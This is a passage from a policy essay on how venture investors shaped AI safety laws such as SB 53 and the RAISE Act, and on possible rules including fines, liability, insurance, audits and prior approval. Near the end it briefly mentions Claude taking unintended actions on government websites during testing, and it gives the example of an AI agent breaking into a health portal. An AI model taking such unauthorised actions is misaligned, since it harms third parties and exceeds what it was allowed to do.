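Appenzeller calls any threshold based on computing power "a time bomb". President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its threshold at 10^26 operations. By the firm's figures, one widely used Nvidia chip can perform about four quadrillion operations a second, so it would need roughly 800 years to reach that number. The firm also says chips have become 1,000 times faster in a decade. If that continues, a single chip could reach the threshold in under ten months by the mid-2030s, and a law meant for giant data centres would apply to hobbyists. The complaint is fair, although legislators would have years to raise the threshold.

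In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) would rather exempt companies by revenue. They suggest borrowing a $550 billion cutoff from a federal competition bill and mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion. Under the federal bill, a company could meet the cutoff through its stock-market value instead of its sales, so the figure is a poor revenue test. Google's parent company had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so a test based only on revenue with a $550 billion cutoff would have exempted Google.

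California set the revenue threshold for large frontier developers at $500 million in SB 53, the lighter law that Newsom signed in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz objected that one company had reached a run rate of $500 million, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, in about 15 months with few employees. But the law counts revenue from the previous calendar year, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. If that company's run rate had risen steadily from zero, it would have earned only about $310 million over the whole 15 months. It would also have had to train a frontier model to qualify as a large frontier developer.

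These laws therefore pose little danger to Appenzeller's seven-person start-up, and SB 1047 would not have applied to it either unless it had spent $100 million on training. The investors still have a reasonable argument about slightly bigger companies, because they want start-ups to compete at the frontier and small teams now sometimes raise more than $100 million. Start-ups also build on models that others release for free, and Appenzeller says fear of lawsuits has already slowed such releases in the United States.

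A revenue threshold can also exempt a well-funded company that has little revenue. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion from investors and plans to sell nothing for years, so it could train an extremely powerful model and still be exempt from most of the duties.

### The money behind Leading the Future

In August 2025 the firm, which had previously argued its position in essays, began funding election campaigns. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, had launched with $100 million and planned to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

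Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded. A news story reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office says Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, after which Congress passed a major cryptocurrency bill.

A few donors supplied most of Leading the Future's money. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a single contribution for the first quarter of 2026, $25 million from the company that manages Andreessen Horowitz's funds, attributed half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. The two had given the same amount the previous August. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks official filings, the network raised $80.8 million. More than 60% came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and another $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The investor Ron Conway's firm, SV Angel,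 gave $500,000.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates claimed to have raised a larger total, over $140 million. The difference may be pledges or money given to Build American AI, an affiliate that does not have to name its donors.

### The 2026 races

Leading the Future's biggest fight was against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in New York City. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill. The network spent about $8 million opposing him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

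After that, the network became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a week before the November election that AI super PACs on both sides had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's money for the general election went to candidates in safe seats.

It lost the three close races it did enter. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent about $5 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

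Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night and would have beaten many of these candidates anyway, so the defeats do not prove that the money was useless. Victories would not have proved much either, because a group can achieve a high success rate by donating to candidates who are already likely to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

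### Overriding the states from Washington

AI companies and investors have asked the federal government to override the states, trying to repeat Uber and Lyft's success in getting Texas to override Austin's rules. If they won in Congress, they would not have to fight in 50 state capitals.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that the provision's supporters were already planning another attempt. In December they failed to get a similar ban into the annual defence bill.

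President Trump then signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" federal approach and directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the states' laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. The threat of a lawsuit could still discourage a governor from signing a strict bill.

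### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act is the clearest documented example of a law becoming weaker during an investor-funded campaign. The New York legislature passed it in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that industry groups had lobbied against it without success. One of these groups was the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs.

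The groups then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, because a New York governor can demand changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. In December she proposed replacing the entire text with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. She signed the bill on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The table compares the three versions, based on accounts by Morrison Foerster, the San Francisco Public Press, Dayen in The American Prospect, and Lapowsky in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

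| | Passed June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it mainly covers | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| What developers must report | Evidence of increased risk | Mostly harm that has already happened | Mostly harm that has already happened |
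| Usual deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the biggest loss. Under the final law, a developer can still release a model that fails the developer's own safety tests. The amendments also weakened the reporting rule. The original bill would have required a developer to tell the state at once if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The amended version generally requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations.

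Investors had pushed hard for a result like this. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Conway and Tech:NYC, a local industry association, each held a fundraiser for Hochul. The super PAC Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores the same week Hochul sent her proposal. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press, "We felt a lot of pressure from the VC community." An anonymous source told Lapowsky that Leading the Future had scared Hochul.

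Hochul's office replied that donations have no effect on government decisions, and the timing has other possible explanations. California had enacted SB 53 in September, which gave Hochul a model text and a reason to want matching rules. Trump was promising his executive order that same week. Alphabet and Meta, which do not depend on venture capital, were lobbying on the bill too. Hochul had also taken money from both sides, as Bores had raised about $250,000 for her at a fundraiser with AI experts and engineers.

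The final text only partly matches what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. It uses a revenue threshold, as the firm had proposed that May, but the threshold is 1/200 of the Texas figure the firm had mentioned. The law also still regulates how companies develop models. Some of Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked. If so, industry pressure does not fully explain the proposal.

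### Venture money for stricter rules

Anthropic, itself a venture-backed company, paid for much of the opposition to Leading the Future. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that the company gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending this money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. Some start-ups and venture firms also supported the RAISE Act.

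By Gage's count, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million on the 2026 races, while the investors' side spent $27.9 million. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's spending higher, at $37.6 million, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

Andreessen Horowitz argues that large developers like regulation because it keeps small rivals out, and Anthropic is now one of the largest. But Anthropic supported SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on companies of Anthropic's size and spares most start-ups. That support would make more sense if Anthropic wanted OpenAI and Google to follow the same rules than if it wanted to keep out small competitors.

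### Few users to rally

Uber won its 2015 fight with New York City partly because its riders sent City Hall thousands of emails. AI investors have had money and lobbyists but no comparable group of users writing to officials on their behalf. The American Innovators Network texted New Yorkers to warn that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs, whereas Uber had asked riders to defend a service they used. The RAISE Act would not have taken ChatGPT away from anyone, and few people will write to a governor to oppose a requirement that OpenAI file incident reports.

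The public mostly disagreed with the investors. Polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about it were favourable. In November 2026 voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Investors might find it easier to mobilise users against a law that blocked a popular model or made it much worse.

### Why the money proves so little

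A political campaign can be worth funding even if it has little influence. Suppose a venture firm expects a strict federal law to take $10 billion off the value of its investments. A $50 million campaign pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that law by half a percentage point. No study of a few elections could detect so small an effect, so the donations are evidence of investors' hopes but reveal very little about the results.

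Super PACs may also influence legislators through fear. White thinks much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from legislators' belief that its super PACs were unbeatable. Spending records don't show when a politician quietly drops a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was. This influence should have weakened after November, when Leading the Future lost all of its close races.

Drafts and letters would be better evidence because they could show who asked for a particular change and when, but those for SB 53 are unavailable. Wiener did not respond when the San Francisco Public Press asked for records of his contacts with the industry, and the legislature declined to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

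## Rules that would change the investor's calculation

Investors have spent tens of millions of dollars opposing AI laws that mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A law's effect on what a venture fund wants from a company depends on how it changes the fund's expected return. In the launch-or-ask example, the fund's stake was worth $66 million more on average if the company launched without permission. Lawmakers can narrow that gap by reducing what a successful launch is worth, or by making the company pay before anyone knows whether it will succeed. They can also prevent the company from gaining users until an official approves.

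### Fines

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same cap for each violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

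Daily fines can grow much larger. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July version would cap fines at $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting and audit rules, and at $10 million per day for defying an emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

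The table applies these caps to the launch-or-ask example. A failed company pays no fine, and the fund owns only a fifth of a successful one, so each dollar of a fine costs the fund three cents on average.

| Rule | Largest fine | Average cost to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act or SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $30,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $90,000 |
| EU AI Act | €15 million | About $500,000 |
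| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | $11 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying a 90-day emergency order | $900 million | $27 million |
| Fine needed to deter the launch | $2.2 billion | $66 million |

The daily fines would add up only if the company kept breaking the rule after officials had noticed, so they would give it a strong reason to stop but much less reason to obey the rule from the beginning.

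Basing the EU's fine on a percentage of revenue doesn't change the calculation much either, because investors value a fast-growing company on the revenue they expect years from now. Suno's valuation in June 2026 was 18 times its annual recurring revenue. At that ratio, the $3 billion company in the example would have revenue of about $167 million. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $5 million, or less than 0.2% of the company's value, so the table uses the €15 million alternative. To reach $2.2 billion, the fine would have to be 13 times annual revenue. An older company worth twice its revenue would lose 1.5% of its value to a 3% fine, so fines based on revenue take a larger share of value from companies that investors expect to grow slowly.

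The company in the example would probably not face the American state fines, because the main duties in both laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

Legislators could raise the caps, but a fine large enough to deter a $3 billion company would bankrupt a smaller one that had made an honest mistake. If the larger company had only an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $4.4 billion to deter it, which is more than it could pay.

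### Making developers pay for harm

Damages rise with the harm a product causes, whereas a fine may depend only on which rule the company broke. Damages also make a successful launch less valuable, provided victims can win in court.

Several proposals would make that easier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would cover victims whom market pressure tends not to protect, such as a government whose health portal an AI agent breaks into.

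Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025 but Congress has not passed, would apply product liability law to AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for a lawsuit.

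A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that its AI model was defective. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, and would give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. The long deadline is fairer to victims, but many early investors would have sold their shares before the claims arrived.

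The usual objection to strict liability is that it would hold back innovation, and it could, because developers can't charge for all the benefits their models create. LawAI, a legal research group, overlooks those benefits when it replies in a commentary that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a model creates $10 billion of value, of which its developer collects $3 billion, and causes $4 billion of harm. Society gains $6 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and would not release the model.

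Strict liability also does little about a company that cannot pay, which, as Shavell found, may take more care under a negligence rule.

### Punishing the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil addresses disasters so large that no one would be able to pay damages, or perhaps even be alive to sue. He argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one.

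Suppose a flaw gives a model a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no developer could pay for the disaster. Suppose the flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident for having taken the larger risk, the developer's expected punitive damages are $1 billion. The developer would then save money by doing any safety work that removed the flaw for less than that.

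Such punitive damages would work better against Anthropic, which could pay $10 billion, than against a start-up that could not. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss, and in this example they are 200 times that loss. Some disasters may also happen without a smaller accident first.

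### Compulsory insurance

Insurers collect premiums in advance, so compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risk it takes even if it later fails. In the earlier accident example, launching carried a 10% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. An insurer would have to charge at least $500 million to cover all of that harm, which is more than the $450 million the company was worth on average. No investor would fund the launch on those terms. Even a policy that covered only about $3.3 billion would cost enough to make asking permission first the better choice.

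Any rule that relies on insurance depends on AI companies finding an insurer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times as much, over pirated books. A month later, the newspaper reported that AIG and two other large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies.

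The insurance rules for nuclear power offer a possible model. American operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. A similar arrangement for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability to that total, so victims or taxpayers bear the risk of any damage beyond it.

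Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a say in which companies can operate. They have little claims history to help them judge a frontier model, and might refuse to cover a new company while accepting a well-known one that was no safer.

### Permission before release

Requiring approval before launch can remove the option of launching before seeking permission. A company would also lose less of its lead by asking if its competitors had to wait for approval too.

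Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The table compares it with the other two main federal proposals, as Hashim and colleagues described them the next day.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
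| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | Government can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Status in December 2026 | House bill from July, since revised by Trahan | Newly introduced in the Senate | House discussion draft |

None of these is law. When this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, bills it hasn't passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Even bills with committee support have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

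The main drawback of prior approval is delay, which hurts start-ups more than established developers. A start-up with $80 million that spends $10 million a month would use up three-quarters of its money during a six-month review, while an established developer could keep selling its approved models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, when it was already the best-known developer. OpenAI may have been sincere about safety, but licensing would also have protected its lead.

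A deadline for officials would limit the delay but could also make the review meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one proposed framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to examine each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The framework's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A company that could release its model once the deadline passed would have little reason to help the testers finish on time.

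The current federal system of voluntary review has a different drawback, because companies and investors can't tell what will pass. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and unclear standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). As with digital music after Napster, that uncertainty may deter investors from backing careful companies as well as careless ones.

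Emergency powers would interfere with fewer companies because most would be spared a long review, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

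### Audits and registration

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

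An audit increases the chance that someone discovers a violation. If the developer has to publish the results, as the FRONTIER Act would require, people who buy shares from early investors can also see the problem, which makes it harder for a fund to profit by selling before a fine arrives.

The weakness of audits is that a developer usually picks and pays its auditor. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier, which requires continuous checks by a licensed verifier, would cover roughly five companies. A verifier that upset one of them would lose a large part of its market. The Act's July version would have required a congressional watchdog to report every year on the verifiers' independence, but developers would still have hired them.

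A mathematical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, suggests that how governments pay private regulators matters a great deal. Companies in the model race to develop a valuable AI system. A company that skips safety work moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is large compared with the cost of safety, the companies are better off all being careful when the chance of disaster is above

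1 − 1/*s*

Without regulation, they tend to settle on being careful only when it is above

1 − 1/(3*s*)

If skipping safety doubles a company's speed, these risk thresholds are 50% and 83%. When the risk is between the two, each company races even though all would gain if everyone slowed down. This comparison includes only the companies' own gains, so harm to outsiders would justify regulation at much lower risk.

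Each company must have a private regulator, which can either pay for good testing or do the job badly. The companies see the regulator's choice before they decide how careful to be. Suppose good testing costs $1 million per company, and the government pays the regulator a $3 million bounty for every violation it catches. If good testing deters every violation, the regulator earns no bounties and loses $1 million per company. A regulator that doesn't test loses nothing. The bounty therefore discourages the good testing the government wants.

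Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead, under which the government pays a regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. With the same figures, the good regulator earns $2 million. The bad one earns nothing, because companies take risks under its supervision and the government withholds its fee. In the model, this arrangement can keep good regulators in the market and deter recklessness. Under uncertainty, it also balances the risk of disaster against unnecessary regulation better than direct government supervision does. If the payments are too generous, however, regulators are more likely to slow down companies whose work is not very dangerous.

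The result comes from a theoretical model rather than from experience with real regulators. It also assumes that the government can find out what a regulator missed. Without that information, the government would pay good and bad regulators the same.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield also supports private regulators, but in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) she proposes a simpler first step, in which developers would register their most advanced models with a national agency. They would confidentially disclose how they trained and tested each model and what they knew about its risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that used an unregistered model would face penalties, so officials could quickly halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

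A registry that let officials suspend a model could reduce the value of a reckless launch even if the developer had no money, because its business customers would have to stop using the model. Those customers would also suffer if their own products depended on it. Officials might be tempted to use the power against a company in dispute with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon, so the registry would need strong rules about when they could suspend a model.

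### Deleting the model

Regulators can also order a company to destroy what it built illegally. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. The following year it ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' permission, and to pay $1.5 million.

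Such an order can wipe out a company's entire value even if the company has no cash. If the $3 billion company in the example owned nothing but its model, losing it would cost more than the $2.2 billion fine, and the fund would prefer to ask permission first. But a popular company also has users, a brand and staff who can build another model, as Suno's did when it replaced its unlicensed ones. If a replacement cost $300 million and the delay reduced the company's value by another $500 million, the fund would still prefer to launch first.

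Anthropic's book settlement required the company to destroy pirated files but not the models it had trained. Deleting a widely used model would harm customers who had done nothing wrong, so a judge may be reluctant to order it. Deletion also achieves little once other people have downloaded the model.

### Reaching investors and executives

Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal to make shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings would put the fund's other assets at risk. California had a similar rule until 1931. The economist Mark Weinstein found no clear change in share prices when the state abolished it, which casts some doubt on the fear that investors would stop buying shares. But shareholders a century ago did not face claims for a cyberattack on a whole country, so funds might react more strongly today.

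A narrower rule would make investors liable only if they controlled the company. As the Napster case showed, investors can respond by giving up control, which may leave founders with less supervision.

Broughman and Wansley doubt that corporate law can regulate the bargain in which investors reward founders for taking risks. The bargain rests on reputation rather than on orders or written promises, so a court would have very little to examine. Directors also owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, who may gain on average from such risks.

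Under corporate law, shareholders can still sue directors who ignore safety altogether. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because they allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. But that suit was over the company's losses, and shareholders of a company that broke the law and made a large profit would have little reason to sue.

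Rules aimed at founders may work better, because a founder cannot spread the risk across many companies. In the launch-or-ask example, the founder preferred to launch only after the fund promised to buy $10 million of the founder's shares early. If the founder had to repay that money when the company failed after breaking the law, asking first would again be the better choice. But a founder who was already rich from selling an earlier company might still launch. Investors would find it harder to compensate a founder for time in prison, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made it a crime to wilfully defy an emergency order. The threat of prison could also lead executives to hide a problem or avoid learning about it.

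### Harm beyond anyone's ability to pay

Fines and ordinary damages stop deterring once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer that could lose everything in a $2 trillion accident has no further financial reason to prevent a $20 trillion one. Holding investors liable raises that limit only by the value of their own assets. Insurance can help with an accident that insurers can cover, and punitive damages can help if a smaller accident happens first and the developer survives long enough to pay.

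To prevent the worst harms, the government needs a way to stop the developer beforehand, through prior approval, an emergency order or a suspended registration. Auditors can supply the evidence, but someone must have the power to act on it. A model can also do damage before its release. Claude's unintended actions on government websites, for example, took place during Anthropic's own tests and internal use. The SAFE draft would therefore have evaluators test models before a company used them internally.

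The draft would also allow CAISI to limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit that covered all the leading American developers would reduce what any of them could gain by racing ahead, though it would not bind their foreign rivals.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the proposal as a minimum that states could add to. The commerce secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, but most other rules would not start for 18 months. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, developers could release many new models before the evaluators started work.
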